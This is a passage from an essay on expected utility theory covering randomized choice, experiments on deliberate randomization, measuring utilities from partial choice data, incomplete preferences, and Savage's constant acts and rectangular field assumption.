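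O'Callaghan asks whether she could say if she prefers this lottery to one with probabilities of 7/16 for doing nothing in the dry, 3/16 for doing nothing in a flood, 1/16 for evacuating in the dry and 5/16 for evacuating in a flood. The second lottery also fails the test, since 7 × 5 isn't 3 × 1. It would result from a planner using a mediocre forecast, who evacuates before five in eight floods and on one in eight dry occasions. O'Callaghan thinks such comparisons make a simple but challenging problem complicated and even more challenging, and he builds a theory in which she compares only actions paired with flood probabilities.

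Being more willing to randomize wouldn't help her. Suppose she could evacuate with any probability, and a flood could have any probability. She could then do nothing when a flood is impossible, or evacuate when one is certain. An even mixture of those two lotteries gives ½ · ½ on the left side of the equation and 0 · 0 on the right, so the set of lotteries that independent action can produce isn't closed under mixing. At any fixed flood probability, she can produce every mixture of her two actions by randomizing, but randomizing can't make her action depend on whether there is a flood.

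### Why the weighted-sum rule never favours a coin

O'Callaghan sees no reason for the planner to consider mixtures of her actions. If she follows the weighted-sum rule, we can prove that she has none. Suppose her outputs lead to mixtures P1, P2, …, Pn, and an independent device picks among them with probabilities q1, q2, …, qn. By the rule,

V(q1·P1 + … + qn·Pn) = q1·V(P1) + … + qn·V(Pn)

Replacing each V(Pi) on the right with the largest of them makes no term smaller, and since the q's sum to one, the total becomes that largest value. So the randomized choice is worth at most as much as the best single output, and exactly as much only if the device picks only outputs tied for best.

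The dispatcher values the valley road at 0.7 and the pass at 0.5, so a fair coin between them is worth 0.6. A coin that favours the valley nine to one is worth 0.68, which is still less than the 0.7 for taking the valley road outright.

The proof doesn't need the full weighted sum. It works for any ranking that satisfies betweenness, which means that a mixture ranks somewhere between its parts. Agranov and Ortoleva note that betweenness is weaker than independence. Philosophers have reached similar conclusions about choosing by chance. Icard (2021), in *Why Be Random?*, takes the argument from Bayesian decision theory to permit random choice essentially only for breaking ties. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, concludes that randomizing is hard to make sense of without accepting some difficult consequences.

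So when a system's outputs leave gaps that a coin could have filled, a chooser who follows the weighted-sum rule loses nothing by them. (Mixtures that no coin could produce are another matter. She would be delighted to have the river route.)

The gaps do matter to anyone who wants to measure her utilities. With the express van out of service, her choice of the valley road over the pass shows only that u(X1) is at least ½. If she is given a coin and asked about tosses between the valley road and leaving the parcel in the depot, she will find the toss that picks the valley with probability 5/7 exactly as good as the pass, because 5/7 × 0.7 = ½. That fixes u(X1) at 0.7. She would never choose this toss for its own sake, since the valley road alone is better.

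### Where a coin can help

Rock-paper-scissors is a counterexample. Suppose a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and the opponent can predict your habits but not your random choices. Playing the same move every time gets you −1 per round, but choosing among the three moves at random, with equal probability, gets you 0 on average whatever the opponent does.

The arithmetic of weighted averages still holds, but the proof also assumes that each output leads to the same mixture however you came to pick it. That assumption fails when an opponent responds to your habits. If you always play rock, you are certain to lose, whereas rock picked at random is equally likely to win, draw or lose. The proof does apply to something that doesn't respond to your habits, such as a river or an opponent whose move is already fixed. Whatever that fixed move is, some single move is at least as good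 as choosing at random.

According to Icard, a chance device also provably helps an agent with finite memory, even one who is ideal in every other respect. Suppose a driver must turn off at the second of two identical junctions but can't remember whether she has passed the first. If she always turns, she turns off too early, and if she never turns, she passes both. If she tosses a fair coin at each junction, she has a one-quarter chance of going straight on at the first and turning at the second, which no fixed rule could make her do.

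The remaining exception is a V that isn't a weighted sum. In the "cautious" model of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, a person has several utility functions for money and can't settle on one. She works out a gamble's certainty equivalent under each function, which is the sure amount exactly as good as the gamble, and values the gamble at the lowest of these amounts.

In one example, the function v gives each of the first 10 dollars four times as much weight as any later dollar. The function w gives each of the first 50 dollars full weight and each later dollar a fifth of that. Gamble A pays $50 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. Gamble B pays $10 or $100 with equal probability.

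| | Certainty equivalent by v | Certainty equivalent by w | Value (the lower one) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $34 | $40 | $34 |
| B | $55 | $35 | $35 |
| Fair coin between A and B | $44.50 | $37.50 | $37.50 |

Flipping a coin between A and B is better than choosing either gamble outright. A scores poorly under v, which penalizes the chance of ending up with nothing, and B scores poorly under w, which discounts the large prize. The mixture doesn't score poorly under either function. *Deliberately Stochastic* develops a model along these lines, in which people randomize to get the best lottery they can construct.

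Something similar happens when nobody can put a probability on the weather. Suppose one output pays a prize only in rain, another pays it only in sun, and a chooser judges each by its worst weather. Either output alone may pay nothing. If a coin picks between them after the weather has settled but before she learns of it, she has an even chance of the prize in either weather. If she tosses the coin first, she is left with one of the two outputs and is as exposed to the weather as before. *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (2025) adopts axioms that treat the two cases differently for this reason. A chooser who gave rain a probability and followed the weighted-sum rule wouldn't care when the coin was tossed.

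### People who randomize on purpose

If people followed the weighted-sum rule, they would have no reason to pay for a coin flip to choose between two options. Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tested whether people randomize deliberately. In their experiment, 80 undergraduates in Los Angeles chose between pairs of lotteries that paid out on the roll of a four-sided die. In one part, each question appeared three times, scattered among other questions, and the subjects weren't told about the repetition. A fourth appearance of each question also let them pay one token (five cents) for a coin flip between the two lotteries. In a later part, Agranov and Ortoleva asked the same question three times in a row, after telling the subjects they would.

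The experimenters paid out a single round, drawn at random from both parts, so a subject couldn't build a portfolio by varying her answers. If she answered the same question three times and chose lottery A twice and lottery B once, she had a two-thirds chance of getting A and a one-third chance of getting B if that question was drawn.

When the repetitions were scattered, 90% of the subjects changed their answer to at least one question. When they were announced and came in a row, 71% still did. Subjects switched almost only on questions that Agranov and Ortoleva had classed as "hard", where neither lottery was clearly better. One of these was a choice between even chances of 10 or 90 tokens and a lottery paying 32, 45, 45 or 56, depending on the die. When one lottery was at least as good on every roll, nobody switched between announced repetitions. 29% of the subjects paid for the coin at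 least once.

Afterwards Agranov and Ortoleva asked them why. Two coders classified the answers of the subjects who had switched in the announced repetitions. They agreed on 52 subjects, 41 of whom said they had switched deliberately, mostly to hedge or diversify. Results were similar in a smaller experiment with ten times the stakes, in which 13 of 26 Caltech students switched.

A person who is exactly indifferent could switch without breaking the weighted-sum rule, but indifference should be rare. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva let subjects randomize at each step of a list in which one option stayed fixed and the other varied. Most subjects randomized in most questions. Agranov and Ortoleva report that subjects choosing between a sure sum and an even chance of $20 or nothing wanted, on average, to randomize for every sure sum between $5.30 and $12. Under the weighted-sum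 rule, only one sum in that range can be exactly as good as the gamble.

But people also switch because they are unsure or careless, and they do so most when two options are close in value. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, point out that in the 2017 experiment the "hard" pairs differed in expected value by at most 7.25 tokens and the "easy" ones by at least 15. Comparing hard and easy pairs therefore can't separate a taste for mixing from ordinary noise. That weakens Agranov and Ortoleva's claim that differences in expected utility didn't explain the switching. The result about announced repetitions is less affected, because noise can explain it only if people judge the same question afresh seconds after answering it.

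Alós-Ferrer and colleagues ran three new experiments. In one, 103 participants chose between the lotteries in 37 pairs four times each, with the repetitions scattered. For each pair, they then chose an urn that would give them one lottery with probability 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1. If people had been switching to produce a mixture they wanted, the proportions in their repeated choices should have matched their urns. The researchers tested for this match and rejected it. In another experiment, 221 participants could take a coin flip that cost money. They took it only 4.5% of the time, and 165 of them never did. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people choose to randomize when an experimenter openly offers them the chance, but deny that this explains why choices are inconsistent in general.

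Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *Beyond Noise*. They repeated the 2017 design in Rome with 109 students and different lotteries. Students switched on 38.4% of the hard questions when the repetitions were scattered and on 27.1% when they were announced. For the easy questions, the rates were 34.3% and 20.4%. They interpret the remaining switching as deliberate. However, one of their "easy" questions offered two lotteries with the same expected value, so it wasn't easy in the earlier sense, and the similar rates for hard and easy questions are therefore weak evidence about noise.

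Deliberate switching does not always reflect a V that favours mixtures, either. In *Stable Randomization* (2020), subjects answered the same question twenty times at once, and a sizable fraction gave mixed answers even when one option was plainly better. Mixing in that case is never optimal under a V that assigns higher value to higher chances of better prizes. These subjects may have been following a rule of thumb about spreading their bets.

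Adeney (2026) used a more direct test in *Motivating Mixtures*. He let 900 online participants mix two lotteries in any proportions they liked, and later offered them a choice between that mixture and one of the original lotteries, again allowing them to mix. Someone who built the mixture because she liked it best should now put all or nearly all the weight on it. Someone who gave lottery A 70% of the weight because she leaned towards A should again put more than half the weight on A. Among the answers that mixed the lotteries, fewer than 15% fitted a real preference for the mixture, and 75% to 80% fitted a noisy preference for one of the original lotteries.

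## How far utilities are fixed when only some mixtures exist

Suppose a new dispatcher takes over the depot, and the owner wants to work out her utilities from her choices. As before, u(X0) is 0 and u(X2) is 1, so only u(X1), or x, is unknown. If the owner knows only how she ranks the three final states, x could be any number between 0 and 1. Then he sees her choose the valley road, which is certain to deliver the parcel a day late, over a courier who has an 80% chance of delivering it on time and otherwise loses it. If she follows the weighted-sum rule, the courier has a utility of 0.8 for her, so x is above 0.8.

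The owner can narrow the range for x by varying the odds. Each time she compares X1 with M(p), the gamble between X0 and X2 with probability p of X2, he learns whether x is above or below p. If he always picks the p halfway along the remaining interval, ten more answers cut its width from 0.2 to about 0.0002. Any finite number of strict preferences still leaves a range of possible values. To fix x exactly, he needs the gamble that she finds exactly as good as X1, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms ensure that there is one if she ranks every mixture.

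He often needs less than that. The river route, with its chances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 of ending in X0, X1 and X2, has a value of 0.5x + 0.3. Since x is between 0.8 and 1, this value is between 0.7 and 0.8. He can tell that she would take the river over the mountain pass, which is worth 0.5, though he has never asked her about either. He can't tell whether she would take the river over a 75% chance of X2, because that depends on whether x is above 0.9.

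### What the ranking of final states settles

Some comparisons have the same result whatever x is. Suppose a ferry loses the parcel with probability 0.25, delivers it late with probability 0.55 and delivers it on time with probability 0.2. The river is more likely than the ferry to deliver the parcel at all (0.8 against 0.75) and more likely to deliver it on time (0.3 against 0.2). So anyone who follows the weighted-sum rule and ranks the final states as the dispatcher does will prefer the river.

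A mixture P first-order stochastically dominates a mixture Q if, for every final state, P gives at least as high a chance as Q of ending in that state or a better one, and for some final state it gives a higher chance. P has higher expected utility than Q for every u that respects the ranking exactly when P dominates Q.

To prove this for the parcel, think of utility as something the dispatcher collects in steps. She gets x if the parcel arrives at all, and a further 1 − x if it arrives on time. So

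V(P) − V(Q) = x · (difference in the chance of arriving) + (1 − x) · (difference in the chance of arriving on time)

Since x and 1 − x are both positive, the total is positive for every x if neither difference is negative and at least one is positive. For the river and the ferry, the total is 0.05x + 0.1(1 − x). But if one of the differences is negative, we can make the total negative by choosing x close enough to 1 or to 0, so some u that respects the ranking gives Q the higher expected utility. The same argument works with more final states, where there are more steps.

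Dominance can't decide between the river and the pass. The river is more likely to deliver the parcel (0.8 against 0.5) but less likely to deliver it on time (0.3 against 0.5), so its expected utility minus that of the pass is 0.3x − 0.2(1 − x), which is positive only if x is above 0.4. Dominance also can't decide between X1 for sure and any mixture that has some chance of X0 and some chance of X2. The owner can learn about x only from her preferences in these open cases. Dominance already settles the choice between the river and the ferry, so asking her about it only checks that she is paying attention.

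### Testing a list of choices

Suppose the owner has listed choices in which she preferred P1 to Q1, P2 to Q2, ..., Pn to Qn. He wants to know whether any utility function u fits them all.

For each choice on the list, we subtract the probabilities in the rejected mixture Q from those in the preferred mixture P. The difference d has one entry for each final state, and its entries sum to zero. Multiplying each entry by the utility of its final state and adding the results gives V(P) − V(Q), which we write as u·d. A utility function u fits the list if u·d is positive for every choice. The list can also include the ranking of the final states, as the choices of X2 over X1 and X1 over X0.

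Some u fits the whole list exactly when we can't multiply some of the differences by positive numbers, add the results, and get zero in every entry. It is easy to show that no u fits if we can do this. Multiplying the sum by u must give zero, because every entry is zero. But if u fit the list, each term in the sum would contribute a positive amount, so the total couldn't be zero.

In the other direction, we have to find a u whenever no such combination exists. Treat each difference as a point in space, with one coordinate for each final state, and consider the set of all weighted averages of these points. By assumption the set doesn't contain zero, so it has a point nearest to zero. That point, read as a list of utilities, fits every choice. To check this, call the point u and move from it a small fraction h of the way towards some difference d. We are still in the set, so we can't have come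 any closer to zero:

|u + h(d − u)|² ≥ |u|²

Expanding the left side, cancelling |u|² and dividing by h leaves 2u·(d − u) + h|d − u|² ≥ 0. We can make h as small as we like, so u·(d − u) can't be negative. Therefore u·d is at least |u|², which is positive.

Mathematicians call a result of this kind a theorem of the alternative, because exactly one of two things exists, here either a fitting u or a combination that sums to zero. The mathematician Paul Gordan proved this version in 1873. (If the list also contains pairs that she finds equally good, each counts as two weak preferences, and a contradiction must use at least one strict preference.)

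Now suppose the dispatcher, who earlier chose X1 over an 80% chance of X2, also prefers a 20% chance of X2 to a 25% chance of X1, with X0 otherwise in both cases. The differences are:

| Choice | X0 | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 over an 80% chance of X2 | −0.2 | 1 | −0.8 |
| A 20% chance of X2 over a 25% chance of X1 | 0.05 | −0.25 | 0.2 |

Four times the lower row plus the upper row is zero in every column, so no u fits both choices. We can also see this from x directly. Choosing X1 over the courier requires x > 0.8, while the other choice requires 0.2 > 0.25x, which means x < 0.8.

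Economists call this the common-ratio pattern, because the chances of X1 and X2 are in the same ratio in both pairs, 1 to 0.8 and 0.25 to 0.2. It is common in experiments, and many people who show it don't want to change either choice. It violates independence, because mixing one part of each upper-row option with three parts X0 gives the options in the lower row.

The test can find contradictions that independence misses when few mixtures are on the list. Suppose the dispatcher still prefers X1 to an 80% chance of X2, but now also prefers a 21% chance of X2 to a 30% chance of X1. These choices require x to be above 0.8 and below 0.7. To show the contradiction using independence, we would mix X1 and the 80% gamble with X0 and compare a 30% chance of X1 with a 24% chance of X2. But the 24% gamble isn't on the list, and her choices violate no instance of independence that uses only the listed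 mixtures. The positive combination still exists, because her preference for X2 over X0 accounts for the difference between the 24% and 21% chances of X2.

Passing the test shows much less when the list is short. With the original four outputs, any ranking that puts the express van first and the depot last fits some x, even if the dispatcher who made it has never thought about averages. The owner could watch her choose among those four roads for years and never see a choice that the weighted-sum rule can't explain.

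He can use almost the same argument to find which new comparisons his list already settles. If some u fits the list, then P − Q is a sum of non-negative multiples of the listed differences exactly when every u that fits the list assigns P at least as high a value as Q. For example, the river minus a 70% chance of X2 is half the difference in the upper row of the table, so her choice of X1 over the courier settles that comparison too.

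### Several utility functions at once

So far the interval for x has described what the owner doesn't know, but there may be nothing more for him to find out, because the dispatcher herself may be unable to settle how bad a day's delay is. Her preferences would then violate completeness, the axiom that any two options can be compared. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had doubts about this axiom, and the economist Robert Aumann thought it hard to accept even as a norm, as McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) recall in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*.

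Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's that doesn't assume it. His approach uses a single utility function which gives P a higher expected utility than Q whenever the person prefers P. The reverse needn't hold, so when the function ranks P above Q, she may prefer P or have no view. Such a function helps her choose, since nothing available is better, by her own lights, than an option that maximizes it. But nobody can recover her preferences from it. (In a correction under the same title, Aumann (1964) reported that one of his theorems was false as stated, though it holds when finitely many linear functions define the preference order.)

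A set of utility functions keeps the missing information. P is at least as good as Q if every function in the set gives P at least as high an expected utility. Suppose the dispatcher can see a day's delay in two ways, and x is 0.6 on one view and 0.9 on the other. Both functions rank X1 above a 50% chance of X2 and below a 95% chance of X2, so she has those preferences too. But only one of them ranks X1 above a 70% chance of X2, and the other ranks it below, so she has no preference between those two.

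Having no preference between two options doesn't mean finding them equally good. She has no preference between X1 and a 70% chance of X2, or between X1 and a 72% chance of X2, though she prefers the 72% chance to the 70% chance. If X1 were exactly as good as the 70% chance, she would prefer the 72% chance to X1.

The set that represents her preferences isn't unique. Her values of 0.6 and 0.9 give the same preferences as the whole interval between them, because V is linear in x, so any preference that holds at both values also holds at every value in between. *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries* (Leonetti 2022) gives the general rule that two sets of functions represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same collection. A set generates its collection by taking all positive multiples of its functions, adding any constants, and including all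 weighted averages and limits of the results.

If the set contains every u that respects the ranking of final states, we get stochastic dominance. If it contains only one function, we get a complete ranking by the weighted sum. A set between these extremes represents a dispatcher who has some views about risk, but not enough to decide every case.

In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok worked out when such a set exists. With finitely many final states, the ranking must be transitive, and every mixture must be at least as good as itself. The ranking must also satisfy independence and continuity. Continuity here means that for any four mixtures P, Q, R and S, the proportions a at which a·P + (1 − a)·Q is at least as good as a·R + (1 − a)·S form a closed set.

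The proof resembles the consistency test. Let C contain P − Q, and all its positive multiples, for every pair in which she finds P at least as good as Q. By independence, whether she finds P at least as good as Q depends only on the difference between them, and adding two members of C gives another member. McCarthy and colleagues describe C as a convex cone, and continuity makes it closed. If she doesn't find P at least as good as Q, then P − Q lies outside C, and an argument like the one about the nearest point gives a u that is never negative on C but is negative at P − Q. This u fits every preference she has, but ranks P below Q. The collection of all functions that are never negative on C therefore represents her preferences.

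Suppose the dispatcher with the only dose of a medicine ranks options by the chance that it arrives at all, and uses the chance of on-time arrival only to break ties. Her ranking is complete and satisfies independence, but it violates continuity, so no set of utility functions represents it. Any function in the set would have to rank a tiny increase in the chance of arrival above any increase in the chance of on-time arrival. This is possible only if on-time and late arrival have the same utility, but then the function couldn't break the ties.

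The number of final states matters too. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok left open whether their result extends to all mixtures of finitely many final states when there are infinitely many final states to choose from. Leonetti answers that it does exactly when we can number the final states 1, 2, 3 and so on. So the result holds if the dispatcher cares which day the parcel arrives. If she cares about the exact moment, her preferences can satisfy independence and a natural form of continuity even though no set of utility functions represents them. McCarthy and colleagues find a similar boundary for mixture spaces in general. Continuity along each line of mixtures is enough in a space of countable dimension, but every space of uncountable dimension has a ranking that meets the conditions and that no set of utility functions represents.

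Leonetti also shows that, without assuming transitivity or continuity, a ranking that satisfies independence and counts each mixture as at least as good as itself corresponds to a family of sets of utility functions. A mixture P is at least as good as a mixture Q when every set in the family contains at least one function that gives P at least as high a value as Q. This is like a firm with several committees, where a proposal passes if at least one member of each committee supports it.

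Economists now use these representations in several ways. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) assigns a set of utility functions to each member of a group and to the planner who acts for them. It treats a person whose functions conflict as reserving judgment. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) takes the preferences such a set represents to be the ones a chooser is confident about, and studies how to extend them to more comparisons. For example, the cautious chooser who liked tossing a coin between two gambles has utility functions that leave some pairs undecided. She completes the ranking by valuing each gamble at the lowest certainty equivalent that any of her functions gives it.

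A set of utility functions can't represent firm preferences for both choices in the common-ratio pattern. If x is at least 0.8 under every function in the set, none of them ranks a 20% chance of X2 above a 25% chance of X1. But the dispatcher whose values for x are 0.6 and 0.9 has no preference in either pair. If she has to choose and picks X1 from one pair and the 20% chance from the other, she hasn't acted against any preference. The owner's test will correctly show that no single u fits her choices, but her preferences don't contradict each other.

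### Separate pieces of a domain

The dispatcher with two values for x has considered every mixture and can't decide between some of them. The flood planner, by contrast, has firm preferences about everything she considers, but she considers only some of the mixtures. She ranks combinations of an action and a flood probability q, such as "evacuate when q is ½". She can mix flood probabilities for either action, so doing nothing gives a line of options from q = 0 to q = 1 and evacuating gives another, but she can't mix an option on one line with an option on the other.

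O'Callaghan asks how much of von Neumann and Morgenstern's result still holds. He assumes that the planner's ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, and that it satisfies a condition he calls congruent betweenness. Suppose evacuating at probability q₁ is exactly as good as doing nothing at another probability, r₁, and evacuating at q₂ is exactly as good as doing nothing at r₂. Then evacuating at the midpoint of q₁ and q₂ must be exactly as good as doing nothing at the midpoint of r₁ and r₂. If there is only one action, this condition amounts to independence.

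Suppose doing nothing has utility 1 if there is no flood and 0 if there is one, so doing nothing at flood probability q is worth 1 − q. Suppose also that she finds evacuating when a flood is impossible exactly as good as doing nothing at q = 0.2, and evacuating before a certain flood exactly as good as doing nothing at q = 0.6. Then evacuating is worth 0.8 without a flood and 0.4 with one, so at flood probability q it is worth 0.8 − 0.4q. Congruent betweenness requires evacuating at q = 0.5 to be exactly as good as doing nothing at q = 0.4, and both are worth 0.6. She should evacuate whenever q is above one third. All four utilities are now on one scale, and she hasn't had to rank any mixture of actions or any lottery in which her action depends on a flood she can't foresee.

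This works because the lines overlap in her ranking. Suppose instead that a flood would only wet a few cellars, while an evacuation would endanger hospital patients. She might then prefer doing nothing at any flood probability to evacuating at any flood probability. We could put evacuating at −1 without a flood and −2 with one, or at −100 and −100.5, and represent her preferences equally well. It would make no sense to ask whether a flood is worse for an evacuated town than for one that stayed put, but she doesn't need an answer to decide, since she will never evacuate. O'Callaghan compares this to weighing people, where nobody needs scales to tell whether a toddler is lighter than an adult.

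His theorem covers any finite number of alternatives. If the ranking meets the conditions, each alternative has a utility in each state of nature such that the weighted sum represents all the preferences. The domain divides into parts, at most as many as there are alternatives. Within each part, the utilities are fixed except for a common zero and unit. Each part can have its own zero and unit as long as the order between the parts is preserved, so comparisons across parts are only ordinal.

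Two alternatives share a scale if their ranges overlap at more than one level. Alternatives that never overlap can still share a scale if a chain of such overlaps connects them. Contact at a single level isn't enough. O'Callaghan (2017), in *Axioms for measuring utility without mixing apples and oranges*, gives the example of an investor who can hold shares in a firm. When she knows only that someone is likely to sue the firm, she wants as few shares as possible. When she also knows that the firm has a promising innovation, she wants as many as possible. Holding no shares is as good as the status quo in both cases, but any other holding is worse in the lawsuit case and better in the innovation case. We can stretch the scale above the status quo without changing the scale below it, so her ranking doesn't determine how her gains compare in size with her losses. The 2017 theorem states exactly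 when a single scale covers everything. Besides the conditions on the ranking, a finite chain of overlapping or touching lines must connect any two options, and anything strictly between two options must also lie strictly between two points on a single line.

This requires the planner to make some odd comparisons. She must say whether she would rather evacuate when a flood is impossible or do nothing when its probability is 0.2, although she will never get to choose the flood probability. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *A Derivation of Expected Utility Maximization in the Context of a Game* requires only that she rank her actions at each flood probability. But we learn less about her utilities from these rankings. In the example, we would learn only that she switches actions when the flood probability is one third. We could add 10 to the utility of both actions in a flood without changing her ranking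 at any probability, so we can't tell from her choices how much worse a flood is than no flood.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's representation also requires a diversity condition. For every four actions and each of their 24 strict orders, there must be some belief at which the planner ranks them in that order. O'Callaghan objects that this excludes most possible choosers. If there are only two states of nature and at least four actions, it excludes all of them. Each action's expected utility is then a straight line over q, and four lines cross at most six times, so the planner can have at most seven of the required 24 strict orders as q goes from 0 to 1. With more states, more strict orders are possible, but an action that is worse than another at every belief still violates the condition because it can never rank first. Perea, in *Expected utility as an expression of linear preference intensity*,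 notes that the condition excludes many natural cases even when no action is weakly dominated.

O'Callaghan also applies his theorem to ordinary lotteries, where the separate pieces are regions of the triangle. The dispatcher may have thought carefully only about two groups of mixtures: those close to X1 or an 80% chance of X2 (the high region), and those close to a 25% chance of X1 or a 20% chance of X2 (the low region). She finds everything in the high region better than everything in the low region. We can represent her preferences by setting x at 0.9 in the high region, where X1 beats an 80% chance of X2 by 0.9 to 0.8, and at 0.6 in the low region, where a 20% chance of X2 beats a 25% chance of X1 by 0.2 to 0.15. The averaging rule holds within each region, and she has the common-ratio pattern.

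O'Callaghan sees no reason why a utility function should extend to mixtures about which she has no preferences. The drawback of his solution is that X1 no longer has a single utility. The two values of x also differ from a set of utility functions, in which every function applies to every pair. Each value applies only in its own region, and if we extended both to the whole triangle, they might rank some pairs she has never considered in the same way. She avoids a contradiction only because O'Callaghan's conditions apply independence within each region and not between them. The low pair is still the high pair mixed with X0, so if she ranks the whole triangle, she can keep both choices only by violating independence.

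## Whether preferences must cover mixtures that cannot occur

A defender of the full domain can give three reasons, against O'Callaghan, why the dispatcher should rank every mixture, whether or not it can occur. First, she might one day have to choose between any of them. Second, even if she never does, she can work out what she would choose. Third, unless she ranks gambles such as M(0.7), nobody can place X1 on a scale between X0 and X2.

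The first reason is weaker than it seems. A dispatcher who hears that the river route has opened can form a preference about it then. She needs the preference earlier only if she must commit in advance, as when she writes standing orders for the year. Those orders need to cover only the routes that might open.

The second reason is sound for ordinary cases, since most planning involves choices that never come up. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) reports that Savage thought it reasonable for an ideally rational person to be able to compare any two hypothetical options. It also argues that this assumption is undemanding, because we can add options to a person's list without forcing her to change her preferences among the old ones. That is true of a bare ranking, where a new option can go anywhere, but not of a ranking that has to obey independence. The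 dispatcher prefers X1 to an 80% chance of X2, and a 21% chance of X2 to a 30% chance of X1. If we add a 24% chance of X2 to her list, she can't put it anywhere without violating independence or giving up a preference she already had.

The argument about scale rests on the owner's need to measure u(X1), which he can't do unless the dispatcher compares X1 with gambles. That gives him a reason to ask her about the gambles, but it doesn't mean she has an opinion about them. O'Callaghan's planner also gets a single scale from fewer comparisons than von Neumann and Morgenstern require.

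*Generalized Qualitative Probability* quotes Savage's remark that there is "some temptation" to let some pairs of acts be incomparable. He nevertheless assumed that every pair is comparable, and his theory requires more comparisons than the dispatcher's triangle does.

### Savage's constant acts

Savage derives probabilities instead of assuming them. He starts from states of the world, which are outside a person's control, and consequences, which are final states. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state of the world.

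Suppose a family is planning Sunday lunch. The weather will be rain or sun, and the possible consequences are a dry picnic, a wet picnic and lunch at home. The family can do two things:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Go on the picnic | wet picnic | dry picnic |
| Stay in | lunch at home | lunch at home |

Three consequences and two states give nine functions, and the family must rank them all. With a perfect forecast they could also picnic only in the sun or only in the rain. Each of the other five has a dry picnic in the rain or a wet picnic in the sun, and one of them gives a dry picnic whatever the weather.

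Savage needs the act that gives the family a dry picnic whatever the weather. It is a constant act, meaning that it has the same consequence in every state, and he uses constant acts to rank consequences. A dry picnic ranks above lunch at home if the family prefers a dry picnic whatever the weather to lunch at home whatever the weather. He then uses this ranking to infer the family's beliefs. If they would rather get the better consequence when it is sunny and the worse one otherwise than get the better one when it rains and the worse one otherwise, they think sun is more likely than rain.

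Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, point out that Savage never states the assumption that every consequence has a constant act, though his proof requires it. According to *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023), if the domain lacks some of the acts with finitely many consequences, Savage's proof strategy isn't feasible, and we can no longer obtain u from V on the constant acts. The two functions then need separate sources, which may suit a case where an employee chooses acts by V and the employer judges the results by u.

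The family could have a dry picnic in the rain by hiring a marquee. But Savage also assumes that a consequence has the same value in every state, and lunch under wet canvas may be worse than lunch in the sun. To keep the values constant, we have to describe the consequences more finely, as "a picnic in sunshine" and "a picnic under canvas in the rain". The constant act for "a picnic in sunshine" then has to provide sunshine while it is raining, which is impossible.

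The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the same difficulty with an example adapted from Savage. A bathing suit is worth more on a trip to the beach than on a trip to the tennis courts, so "I have a bathing suit" can't be a consequence, but "I bring a bathing suit to the beach" can. A constant act with this consequence takes the suit's owner to the beach in every state of the world. Gaifman and Liu recount Peter Fishburn's observation that two states might have no possible consequence in common. If a final state describes everything the family cares about, including the weather, no final state can occur in both rain and sun, so there are no constant acts.

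### The rectangular field assumption

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, sets out Savage's model as a table with a row for each prospect and a column for each state of nature. Savage's theory requires a ranking of every row we could write by putting any consequence in any column. Broome calls this the rectangular field assumption. If the states are rain and sun, and we plot the consequence in rain on one axis and the consequence in sun on the other, the prospects to be ranked fill the whole rectangle.

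*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a recent post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the example of a nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. A person may think it physically absurd that any action of hers could bring this about, but she must still say whether she prefers it to the reverse.

Some rows are contradictory, not just absurd. If the dispatcher tosses a coin for the last seat in the van and cares whether the toss is fair, the final state on heads is "Ann travels, and Bob has lost a fair draw". The rectangular field includes an act that yields this same final state on both heads and tails. But if Ann gets the seat either way, there was no fair draw for Bob to lose. The final state on heads includes a fact about what would have happened on tails, so we can't choose the two outcomes independently. People who save the independence axiom by writing fairness into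 final states therefore rule out acts that Savage's theorem requires.

### Not on offer, causally impossible and contradictory

An option can be unavailable in three ways, and the arguments for ranking it fare differently in each.

M(0.7) is possible, although no road currently gives a 70% chance of on-time delivery and a 30% chance of losing the parcel. The dispatcher might meet a courier with those odds next year, she can easily imagine one now, and the owner could arrange a real choice to measure her utilities. In this case, all three arguments make it reasonable to ask her for a preference, but they don't show that she has one before anybody asks.

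Other options are causally impossible. Nothing anyone could do would bring them about, although we can describe them without contradiction. Broome's example is a gamble in which tomorrow will be fine if a coin lands heads. The flood planner's lotteries belong here too if they make her action depend on a flood that nobody can foresee. She needn't prepare for such choices. (She could be wrong about what is possible, but she can wait for some sign that she is.)

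It is less clear whether a person can imagine impossible mixtures well enough to have preferences about them. Gaifman and Liu discuss Savage's example of a man making an omelet, who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. Savage's theory includes an act that produces a good six-egg omelet even if the sixth egg is rotten. They accept that the man can imagine this miracle, but doubt that he should have to take it seriously enough to rank it alongside everyday options.

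I think their doubt is partly about what else to imagine.

If a coin controls the weather, the dispatcher has to decide whether forecasts still work and whether the coin also controls the river. Her preference between such gambles may depend on these assumptions, in which case the owner learns about them as well as about her utilities.

A picnic in sunshine during rain is contradictory, and so is a fair draw that Ann was bound to win. None of the arguments works for these cases, because nobody will face the choice and there is no situation to imagine. We could still give the row a value by averaging the utilities of its entries, but we would already need to know those utilities, so the row can't help us measure them.

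### Ramsey's offers

Jeffrey's alternative to Savage begins with a complaint about how Ramsey measured utilities. In Elliott's reconstruction of the method (*Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*, 2017), an experimenter persuades a person that he has "the power of the Almighty" and offers her whole courses of the world. She might choose between one world for certain and a gamble that gives her a second world if a proposition P is true and a third if it is false.

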